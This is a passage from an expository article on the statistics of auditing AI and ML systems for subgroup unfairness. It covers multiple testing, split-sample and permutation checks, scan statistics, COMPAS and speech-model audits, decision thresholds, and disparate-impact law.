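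When auditors search finer subgroups, the shrinking samples are a bigger problem than the growing number of tests. A Bonferroni correction requires a gap of 3.0 standard errors for twenty tests, 4.3 for 2,592 and 5.4 for 920,000. But if auditors divide 10,000 people into 2,592 equal groups instead of twenty, each group shrinks from 500 people to about four. At an error rate of 10%, the standard error then rises from 1.3 percentage points to about 15.

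### Why the worst group is partly a product of the search

A sufficiently flexible search can find unfairness in any system that makes mistakes. As Kearns and colleagues point out, one possible group is just the people the system got wrong. Its error rate is 100%, but we can't infer from this how the system would treat anyone else.

Less flexible searches have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in every group, and each group has 100 people. With twenty groups, the highest observed error rate will average about 16%. With 2,592 groups, it will average about 22%, which is four standard errors above the true rate. An ordinary test, which doesn't correct for the search, would give a group with that rate a p-value of about 0.00006, even though a search this wide will usually find such a group when there are no gaps.

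Auditors can also search subgroups without noticing. If they try several ways of dividing people by age and report only the one with the clearest result, they have carried out several tests. Suppose group B consists of everyone over 80, and the system made no mistakes about the five members who are 81. Redefining the group as everyone over 81 leaves 5 mistakes among 20 people. The error rate rises from 20% to 25%, and the p-value falls from 0.096 to 0.025.

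Auditors who start with five age bands can merge neighbouring bands in 16 ways, and they can group six ethnicities in 203 ways. With five possible decision thresholds as well, there are 16,240 ways to set up the audit. Even an auditor who tries only six of them and reports one has carried out a search. Correcting for the twenty groups in the final table would not account for that search.

### Searching one half and testing the other

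The simplest remedy is to split the people tested into two halves at random. Auditors can search the first half however they like, including by eye, then write down the group they found and test it on the second half. An ordinary p-value from that test is valid, as it would be for a fresh sample. If they test several groups on the second half, they need to correct only for those.

Zhang and Neill checked their own findings this way on several datasets and types of model. The biased groups they found in one half of the data were biased in the same direction in the other half, but less strongly, as one would expect if they had ranked highest partly by chance.

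Splitting the data reduces power. If group D's true error rate is 17%, a single test on all 100 members has about a 65% chance of detecting the gap. With only 50 members in the second half, the chance falls to 34%. A one-sided test would raise it to about 48%, and is reasonable here because the first half has already indicated the direction of the gap. Both second-half figures assume that the search of the first half picked out D.

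The auditors should divide the data by person. If one speaker's recordings appear in both halves, a high error rate for that speaker will seem to confirm a problem affecting the speaker's whole group. Even a proper split only shows that the gap exists in the population the auditors sampled. A sample from another hospital or country would be a harder test.

### Comparing the worst gap with shuffled results

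Auditors who cannot spare half their data can measure how large a gap the search finds by chance:

1. Run the whole search and record the largest gap, measured in standard errors.
2. Shuffle the system's mistakes at random among the people, leaving each person's attributes as they are. (For false positive rates, shuffle only among people whose right answer is no.)
3. Run the same search on the shuffled data and record its largest gap.
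4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, perhaps 999.
5. Count how many shuffled searches found a gap at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. This is the p-value.

Shuffling breaks any connection between people's attributes and the system's mistakes, but keeps the size of every group and the overlaps between them. It therefore accounts for everything tried in the search, as long as the auditors repeat the whole search after each shuffle. They can't easily do this for choices they made by eye.

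Shuffling also avoids relying on the normal distribution for very strict thresholds, because it estimates how often chance produces such extreme results. In the example of 2,592 groups of 100 people, a Bonferroni correction based on standard errors would require 23 mistakes to flag a group. At least one group would reach that number by chance about 26% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

A small p-value from this method is evidence that errors are related to attributes somewhere in the data, but weaker evidence that the search identified the right subgroup. If a system serves all women badly, the search might return only women under 40 in one city because chance made their error rate the most extreme.

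### Scan statistics

A scan statistic scores each group by comparing two explanations of its results: that the group has its own error rate, or that it shares the overall one. For k mistakes among n people, a group rate of r = k/n and an overall rate of p,

score = k × ln(r/p) + (n − k) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) uses an equivalent score to search for high false positive rates. The score is roughly half the square of the gap measured in standard errors. In the invented audit, it is 5.4 for A, 4.9 for C, 2.3 for D and 1.1 for B.

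Checking 920,000 groups one at a time would be slow, so Zhang and Neill improve a group step by step. They keep all but one attribute fixed and find the best combination of values for that one. They then do the same for another attribute, and continue until the score stops rising. The score's mathematical properties let them find the best combination for an attribute without trying them all. The procedure can stop at a group that isn't the best overall, so Menghani and colleagues repeat it from several random starting points.

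In simulations, the scan was most useful for biases spread over several related groups. Zhang and Neill added a bias that affected only 100 people. When they spread it over several related combinations of attributes, the scan detected it in roughly 60% of simulations, while a lasso regression detected it in about 25%. When all 100 people had the same combination of two or three attributes, the lasso did better.

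They also applied the scan to COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Using records of 6,172 defendants, they looked for groups whose predicted risk did not match how often they reoffended. To calculate p-values, they generated artificial outcomes from the predicted risks and scanned those too. The scores clearly gave too little weight to previous offences, so they adjusted for these and scanned again:

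| Group | People | Predicted to reoffend | Did reoffend | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% | below 0.005 |
| Women charged with misdemeanours who scored 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% | 0.035 |

The result for young men is easier to believe because their group is large and simple to describe. The group of women includes those with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 but not 4, 5, 7 or 8, for no obvious reason. The search may well have left those scores out because the women who received them happened to fit the pattern less well.

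Kearns and colleagues criticise the scan for allowing every possible group, which they say creates a severe multiple testing problem. The simulated p-values account for the size of the search, but they don't correct the estimated gap, which will still tend to be too large. A wider search also needs stronger evidence to detect anything. Restricting the search to simpler groups reduces both problems, but risks excluding the group that matters.

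### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès calculate a margin of error for every group together, so that auditors can look at any group they like afterwards. Their method uses the bootstrap:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the people tested.
2. Calculate how far each group's gap has moved from its original value, and multiply by a factor that depends on the group's size.
3. Record the largest of these movements.
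4. After many repeats, find the value that 95% of the largest movements stay below, and use it to set each group's margin.

In large samples, all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability, so they remain valid for a group that the auditors picked because it looked worst. The method also accounts for overlaps between groups, which makes it less strict than a Bonferroni correction.

Without the factor in step 2, tiny groups would produce the largest movements and force a wide margin on every group. In the simplest version of the method, halving a group's size quadruples its margin, so the bounds are useless for small groups. In a rescaled version, halving the size multiplies the margin by the usual 1.4, provided the group is above a minimum size, set at 1% of the sample. In one simulation, rescaled bounds designed to all hold at once 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100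 people and 88% with 1,600.

They then audited COMPAS on 6,781 defendants, counting scores of 5 or more as high risk. Race, sex and age defined 48 groups, including some that left one or more attributes unspecified. They used their less strict procedure to flag groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above the average. Journalists had already reported a high rate for Black defendants. Using these finer groups, they traced it to younger Black defendants and also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25.

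A search for a different kind of error gave different results, flagging women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Among defendants labelled high risk, the share who went on to reoffend was at least 5 points below average in each of these groups. These three findings are not independent, because each group contains the next. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) also found that the result depended on the measure. Its scan found highly significant evidence of bias against Black defendants, strongest for Black men, when it compared people with the same outcome, but no significant bias when it compared people with the same prediction.

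The results for young men seem to conflict even more directly. Their high false positive rate suggests that COMPAS is too harsh on them, yet Zhang and Neill found that it underestimated their risk. Both findings can be true because a group's false positive rate depends partly on its underlying risk. Menghani and colleagues give an extreme example in which everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending and everyone in another has a 49% chance. A tool that knows these risks exactly and labels everyone above 50% as high risk has a false positive rate of 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. They propose allowing a gap in false positive rates up to a chosen multiple of the difference in underlying risk. Searching subgroups can show that a gap is larger than chance would produce, but it can't show which measure of error is the right one.

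### Searching 47,736 groups of speech recordings

Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, in *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, automated the search for subgroups in speech recognition. They described each recording by the speaker's sex, age and country, where these were known, and by features such as speaking speed and silences. They examined every combination that covered at least 3% of the recordings. One dataset of 3,793 recorded spoken commands had 47,736 such groups.

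They called a gap significant if it was more than about two standard errors and described no correction for the number of groups. If the system had treated all the recordings alike, about 2,200 of the 47,736 groups would have passed this test by chance.

Their main findings may still be true. The worst group was commands that mentioned no location, spoken fast by men aged 22 to 40 in recordings with a lot of silence. The system understood 60.5% of these, compared with 91.7% overall. This gap was 7.1 standard errors, well above the 4.9 that a Bonferroni correction for 47,736 tests requires.

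The evidence from LibriSpeech, which had 2,620 recordings and 2,414 groups, is weaker. The worst group was women speaking fast in short recordings with few pauses. Their word error rate was 17.3%, compared with 6.1% overall. This gap is 4.2 standard errors, just below the threshold of about 4.3 after correction. The calculation also treats recordings as independent, although each of LibriSpeech's test sets has at most 40 speakers. Women did worse than men under the same conditions in LibriSpeech, but men did worse in the dataset of commands, so neither result supports a general claim about sex.

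Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, searched Amazon's voice assistant data without any demographic labels. They sorted speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices and picked out the 10% of clusters in which the system was least confident of its transcriptions. The word error rate in those clusters was 65% higher than for everyone else. Groups based on the demographics of US postcodes showed a 42% difference and covered only 0.8% of the data, although the 65% and 42% figures come from different datasets.

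Choosing clusters by the system's confidence instead of its errors gives random errors less influence on the choice. However, a cluster of similar voices has no name, and the people in it may not know that they share a problem. Some of the measured errors may also be mistakes by the human transcribers. All three transcribers disagreed about 16.7% of the recordings from the worst clusters, compared with 11.8% of the rest.

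### Training a model against uncertain gaps

Besides judging a model by its subgroup gaps, developers can penalise it for each gap during training. When the gaps are mostly noise, the penalty can make the model less accurate without making it fairer. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" to mean the point where the uncertainty about a gap becomes larger than the gap.

The paper proposes measuring only the part of each gap that noise cannot explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the result is zero. With the Wilson intervals for the invented audit, this gives 1.8 points for C, 0.9 for D, 0.4 for A, and zero for B and E. The training method uses a similar threshold, so gaps well below it have almost no effect on the model.

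The German Credit dataset shows why this can matter. The training data held 500 people in 32 groups, an average of 16 per group, and almost none of the gaps was statistically significant, so they might not have been real. Under a strong fairness penalty, log loss, which is lower for better predictions, stayed at about 0.53 with the threshold but rose to about 0.69 without it. At 0.69, the model was almost useless, since giving everyone a 50% risk would score about the same.

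Removing the threshold made no difference on the COMPAS data, and on the Adult income data it did harm only under stronger penalties. The paper's comparisons with other methods also somewhat favour its own method, because they measure fairness by the part of each gap that is statistically certain. A model can do well on this measure while failing a group of ten people. The paper acknowledges that its method can leave a real gap in a small group uncorrected.

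### Subgroup claims in education research

Education researchers have searched subgroups for decades, mostly to find those that benefit more than others from a programme. In *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, von Hippel and Schuetze (2025) review how well claims about such differences have held up. Four large projects repeated published studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half of the average effects appeared again, but only one in five of the differences between groups or conditions did. In medicine, a review found 117 subgroup claims in the abstracts of clinical trials. Other researchers had tried to repeat only five, and all five attempts failed.

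The well-known claim that small classes benefit Black pupils more comes from Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned pupils in 79 Tennessee schools to small or regular classes. Small classes raised kindergarten reading scores by 0.31 standard deviations for Black pupils and 0.15 for white pupils. Many researchers concluded from this that the benefit was larger for Black pupils, but they had tested the effect in each group separately. When von Hippel and Schuetze tested the difference between the two effects, the p-value was 0.12. Later reductions in class size in California and Florida showed no sign of a larger benefit for Black children.

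Findings about finer groups have been no more reliable. One study found that physical education reduced body weight only for boys in fifth grade. Another found a benefit only for girls in kindergarten and first grade who were already overweight. Neither result appeared in later data.

A study can have a large total sample but little evidence about each group. Von Hippel and a colleague compared 92 Texas teacher training programmes using data on over 5,000 teachers and 200,000 pupils, but half of the programmes had fewer than 30 teachers. Seven programmes differed significantly from the average, when chance alone would produce four or five. After correction for multiple testing, none did, and only one came close, with a p-value of 0.055. In another study, of about 6,000 children, the claim that Black teachers were more likely to place Black pupils in gifted programmes depended on about ten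 pupils and was not replicated in a later sample.

When power is low, a search finds fewer of the real differences, and a larger share of its significant results is false. von Hippel and Schuetze calculate that if researchers test five false differences for every real one, with the 18% power typical of psychology studies, 58% of their significant results will be false. Like Wang, they advise researchers to choose their comparisons in advance, and they would limit these to differences the researchers have a specific reason to expect.

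These results are a warning for fairness audits, but the failure rate there may differ. Differences in how groups respond to a school programme are usually small, whereas the police face-search software wrongly matched Black women about 25 times as often as Black men. A search is more likely to find something real when gaps are that large. An auditor can also often test a suspected gap by running the same system on new people, which is much easier than repeating an experiment in 79 schools.

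## The questions on which the views part

The rival rules disagree about all five of the unusual groups in the invented audit:

| Group | Errors | Uncorrected test | Bonferroni | Cohen's d of at least 0.2 | 5-point margin | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 of 10,000 | gap | gap | too small | acceptable | gap |
| B | 5 of 25 | not shown | not shown | gap | unclear | not shown |
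| C | 60 of 400 | gap | gap | too small | unclear | gap |
| D | 17 of 100 | gap | not shown | gap | unclear | not shown |
| E | 0 of 25 | not shown | not shown | gap | unclear | not shown |

(The last column counts a gap if the pooled 95% interval excludes 10%, and assumes a between-group standard deviation of 3 points. E's gap is in the group's favour.)

Bonferroni and the pooled estimate lead to the same conclusion for all five groups. Bonferroni and Cohen's d lead to different conclusions for all five, because d doesn't depend on the number of people and the largest gaps here are in the smallest groups. The margin gives a clear result only for A, the largest group.

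These disagreements stem from different views on what the auditors are asking, which mistake is worse, who has to prove their case, and how often to expect error rates to differ between groups.

### What are the auditors asking?

Some of the verdicts in the table don't contradict each other, because some concern whether a gap exists and others concern how large it is. The two tests and the pooled estimate indicate that A's gap is almost certainly real, and d and the margin indicate that it is small.

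Auditors can also test whether the system has any gaps at all by measuring each group's gap in standard errors, squaring it, and adding up the squares. If the fifteen ordinary groups are all at exactly 10%, the total is 33.2. If all twenty true rates were 10%, the total would exceed 31.4 only 5% of the time, so the auditors can reject that hypothesis. But the test doesn't show which groups differ.

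Which group is worst off depends on the rate used. B has the highest measured error rate, but C has the highest pooled rate. C's position is uncertain, since the pooling model gives it only a 58% chance of having a higher true rate than D.

Auditors also have to decide whether to adjust for other differences between groups before comparing them. In Wang's example, a language model's answers are scored from 0 to 10 for harshness. Answers to one group score 1.5 points higher on average, but that group's prompts are also harder. Among equally hard prompts, the gap is 0.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.1. The group still experiences the full 1.5-point gap. Wang recommends reporting both gaps, because adjusting for the wrong variable can hide a real disparity. For example, if one group's prompts look "hard" only because the difficulty score is biased against its dialect, adjusting for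 difficulty hides part of the harm.

Which of these questions matters depends on the decision the audit will inform, so more data cannot settle it. Auditors can settle it by writing down that decision before they see any results. For example, a developer with time to fix one problem needs a ranking, while a member of group D wants to know about group D.

### Which mistake is worse?

Suppose that q is the probability that a gap is real, F is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M is the cost of missing a real gap. Then:

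- acting costs (1 − q) × F on average, because it is a mistake only if the gap isn't real
- not acting costs q × M on average, because it is a mistake only if the gap is real

Acting is cheaper when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F. Rearranging this gives the rule:

act when q > F ÷ (F + M).

If a missed gap is nine times as bad as a false alarm, auditors should act when q is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed gap.

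A p-value cannot stand in for q. The pooling model does supply a probability, but the auditors first have to say what counts as a real gap:

| Group | Chance that the true rate is above 10% | Chance that it is above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| A | over 99.9% | practically zero |
| C | 99.9% | 23% |
| D | 95% | 24% |
| B | 77% | 13% |

If only gaps above 5 points matter and missing one is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the auditors should act on B, C and D, even though B's gap was not significant in either test. If the two mistakes are equally bad, they should act on none of the four. They should start acting on C and D when a missed gap is a little over three times as bad as a false alarm, and on B when it is about seven times as bad. Auditors therefore need only a rough idea of whether their own ratio is above or below these thresholds.

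The column for rates above 10% is a poor basis for action. Under the model, even an untested group has a 50% chance of a rate above 10%, so with that threshold the auditors would act on groups they had no data on. An untested group has only a 5% chance of a rate above 15%.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on which action the auditors take. Testing another 170 members of group D does little harm if the gap turns out to be a false alarm, while withdrawing a useful medical system could harm every patient. The same auditors could reasonably set a 5% threshold for collecting more data and a 50% threshold for withdrawal. Wang similarly argues that the inconclusive 10-point gap in selection rates should prompt auditors to collect more evidence and consider whether the possible harm justifies precautions in the meantime.

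This simple rule treats every real gap as equally harmful. In practice, the harm depends on the size of the gap, the number of people affected and how serious each mistake is. Records of what happened to patients whom a model failed to flag, or tests of whether an attempted repair made the system less accurate, can narrow the disagreement. People may still disagree about how to weigh harm to one group against harm to another.

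### Who has to prove their case?

When the data can't settle whether a system is fair, the audit's result depends on what the auditors assume at the start. Himmelreich and colleagues set out two tests with opposite starting points. In the optimistic test, auditors presume that the system serves every group well enough and look for evidence that it doesn't. In the pessimistic test, they presume that it fails at least one group and look for evidence that it serves them all.

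Each test gives the highest accuracy that it can certify for every group. If m is a group's measured accuracy and n is its number of people, then

optimist's limit = the lowest value in any group of m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

pessimist's limit = the lowest value in any group of m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

The multiplier is 1.64 rather than 1.96 because these are one-sided tests at the 0.05 level. Group B, with 25 people and 80% measured accuracy, has a standard error of 8 points and a margin of 13 points. The optimist can certify it up to about 93%, and the pessimist only up to about 67%.

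Here are both limits for the invented audit:

| Group | Measured accuracy | Pessimist's limit | Optimist's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| B | 80% | 66.9% | 93.1% |
| C | 85% | 82.1% | 87.9% |
| D | 83% | 76.8% | 89.2% |
| E | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The optimist certifies the whole system up to 88% accuracy, a limit set by C, while the pessimist certifies it only up to 67%, a limit set by B. If the auditors require 85% accuracy in every group, which allows a 15% error rate, 5 points above the 10% rate, the system passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's.

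Both tests check whether every group gets good enough results, not whether all groups get equal ones. A system could be 86% accurate for one group and 99% for another and still meet an 85% standard. Himmelreich and colleagues consider this an advantage because a developer cannot pass by making the system worse for the group it serves best. Someone who thinks fairness means equal treatment would still object to the 13-point gap.

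The formulas have the same flaw as the Wald interval, so even the pessimistic estimate of group E's accuracy is 100%, from a sample of only 25 people. A one-sided Wilson interval would put the lower limit at about 90%.

### Incentives to collect data

The choice between the two tests also affects whether developers want to learn more about small groups. Suppose that B's measured accuracy stays at 80% as the auditors test more of its members:

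| People tested | Pessimist's limit | Optimist's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 67% | 93% |
| 100 | 73% | 87% |
| 400 | 77% | 83% |

The developer gains by testing more people under the pessimist's test but loses by doing so under the optimist's test, where it does best by testing as few members of B as possible.

Himmelreich and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. They started with 20 datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness and dropped two on which their models made no mistakes. For each of the other 18, they found the group that set each limit. They then trained new models using 10% of that group's data, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and did the same with shares of the whole dataset. Accuracy and both limits tended to rise as the data grew, so the optimist's test didn't discourage collecting more data for these datasets.

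They ran a similar check on the size-weighted gap that Kearns and colleagues proposed. In the Adult income data and a bank's records, adding data from a small group alone made the system look less fair for every small group they examined. When they added data from all groups in proportion, the weighted gap stayed about the same or fell.

The encouraging result for the optimist's test has limits. The extra data went into training the models, which can make them better. An auditor who only tests more people doesn't change the model, so the incentive in the table above remains. The researchers also measured accuracy partly on people whose data had trained the models, so they may have overestimated accuracy on new people. Some of the groups were also tiny. In one dataset, the pessimist's limit was −11%, which is impossible for an accuracy, because of a single Hawaiian girl.

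A better study would let developers choose how many people to test under each rule and record their choices. Even without such a study, there is a practical argument for putting the burden on the developer, who can usually test the system on more people much more cheaply than members of a small group can. The argument is weaker when the developer cannot find enough people either, because the group is very small or its members are reluctant to share their data.

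### The burden of proof in US employment law

Courts have had to divide this burden in cases about hiring and promotion. These cases concern unequal selection rates, not a system's mistakes, but they raise the same problem of small samples. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out the three steps of a claim that a seemingly neutral practice has unequal effects:

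1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less disparity.

The first step resembles the optimist's test and is hard for a small group to pass, so a group like B could have a serious problem and be unable to prove it. *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim*, a report by the law firm Constangy, describes a man who argued that an interview-based promotion process disadvantaged men. The judge found his statistics insufficient, partly because the sample was small. The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), make a similar exception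 for small numbers.

The four-fifths rule is not a reliable substitute for a significance test. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculated that the rule would miss many real cases of discrimination and wrongly condemn fair practices a substantial share of the time. Courts use both methods, which often give conflicting results. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, a federal appeals court declined to follow the guidelines' requirement that a statistically significant disparity also be practically significant. Under the court's approach, a gap like A's could be enough to pass the first step, even though it is only one point.

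In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published *Title VII and AI*, its guidance on applying the law to hiring tools that use AI. The federal government has since turned against claims based on unequal effects. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent. The Office would presume that an employer's practices are related to the job, and require workers to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that a better alternative exists.

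Part of its argument is about the harm false alarms do. Employers who fear being sued over a disparity may make decisions based on race to avoid the disparity. The opinion cites a case from New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam and the city threw out the results. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that this was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable. People who had earned a promotion were denied it because the city acted on a statistical gap. Supporters of the older approach put more weight on people kept out of jobs by unnecessary tests, which was the Supreme Court's concern when it first allowed these claims in 1971.

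The opinion does not change the statute or end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It has also voted to propose ending the requirement that employers report workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. With both changes, workers would need stronger proof, and the government would have less data in which to find a disparity.

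### Are groups expected to differ?

People who expect most groups to differ need less evidence to believe in a particular gap. Suppose that a share r of all groups have real gaps, and that each test has 50% power and a 5% false alarm rate. The probability that a significant gap is real is then

0.5r ÷ (0.5r + 0.05(1 − r)).

The same reasoning gives the probability that a group has a real gap even though its result was not significant. The last column of the table shows how often significant gaps would be significant again in new data, if each new test had 80% power to detect the true gap:

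| Groups with real gaps | Real, if significant | Real, if not significant | Significant again in new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 53% | 6% | 44% |
| 50% | 91% | 34% | 73% |

Under the 10% threshold from the cost rule, the right decision depends on how many groups have real gaps. If 1% do, the auditors should not act even on a significant result, so they need a stricter test. If 10% do, they should act only on significant results. If half do, they should act on every group, including those with no significant gap. Supporters and critics of correction can therefore agree on the costs and the mathematics but reach opposite conclusions because they expect different numbers of real gaps.

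Pooling depends on the same expectation. With a between-group standard deviation of 3 points, D's pooled interval includes 10%. With 6 points, D's pooled rate rises from 13.5% to 15.6% and its interval, 10.3% to 20.9%, excludes 10%, so D is declared to have a gap, as A and C are.

Unlike the choice of costs, this question has a factual answer for any given kind of system, and auditors can estimate it by retesting the gaps they declare. If the new tests have 80% power, about 20% of the declared gaps were real if one in five recurs, and about 93% were real if three in four recur. Differences between groups recurred at the lower rate in the social science projects described earlier, though those studies did not all have 80% power and did not concern errors by software.

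A useful record of retests would include every gap auditors declared, not just those someone found interesting enough to check. Each retest would need a larger new sample than the observed gap suggests, because declared gaps tend to be exaggerated. Retesting some groups with no declared gap would show how many real gaps the first audit missed.

### Do fairness conclusions survive new samples?

Testing new people is expensive, so researchers more often reuse the data they have. In *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023) studied ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide a dataset into ten parts and test a model on each part after training it on the other nine. They divided the German Credit data in 10,000 different ways and compared several methods for making models fairer. The measured gap between groups varied more across these divisions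 than accuracy did.

They then asked how confident someone could be that one method beats another on both accuracy and fairness. For each group, they took the counts of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, and worked out which true rates were plausible. They drew new counts from those rates and recalculated both measures. In each of these comparisons, the first method had looked better on both:

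| Dataset | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Chance that the first method wins on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84% and 83% | 7 and 9 points | 41% |
| German Credit | 73% and 71% | 5 and 11 points | 31% |
| German Credit | 69% and 61% | 5 and 15 points | 23% |
| German Credit | 71% and 61% | 11 and 15 points | 14% |

If two methods were equally good and the two measures were independent, each method would win on both about 25% of the time. The German Credit results therefore provide almost no evidence that the first method is better, even where its measured gap was 10 points smaller. In the last row, the second method was more likely to win on both, with a probability of 32%.

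The researchers drew new counts as well as new true rates, so these figures describe how the methods would compare in another sample of the same size. Because that sample would have its own noise, the figures understate how confident we can be about which method is truly better. They are still the right figures for judging whether a published comparison would replicate.

Ten-fold cross-validation also makes a dataset look more informative than it is, because the ten models share most of their training data. Barrainkua and colleagues correct for this with the design-effect formula used for repeated recordings. If the correlation between results from the ten parts is 0.1, 1,000 test results count as about 526 independent ones.

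Repeating an audit can measure several kinds of instability, which researchers need to distinguish. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) compares two designs. In one, researchers train a new model on each sample of 1,000 people and measure its fairness. In the other, they train one model and test it on repeated samples of 1,000. The second design shows how much an audit of a finished system could vary with the people tested. The first also includes variation from retraining the model, which matters when choosing a training method but not when auditing a system already in use.

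*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) covers variation from both training and test sampling. The researchers trained models five times from different random starting points, and each time resampled 1,000 test documents to get an interval for the change in the gap between groups. The interval did not consistently exclude zero across the five runs for any of the seven legal articles they examined. A single run could have suggested a change that the others did not support. But the ethnic group they studied appeared in only 136 documents, or 59 under a stricter definition, so they could easily have missed a real change.

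Agreement between runs can also be misleading. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested a method for correcting bias in an early warning system by running it 20 times with different random seeds. The results by gender and residency were identical across runs. The results by age varied only for the smallest group, 778 people of unknown age, whose false positive rate changed by up to half a percentage point. All 20 runs used the same people, so they could not show how the results would change with different people. The method also selected the smallest group for help without checking which group the system served worst. It altered 706 predictions for international people in every run, and would have selected that group however many mistakes the system made about its members.
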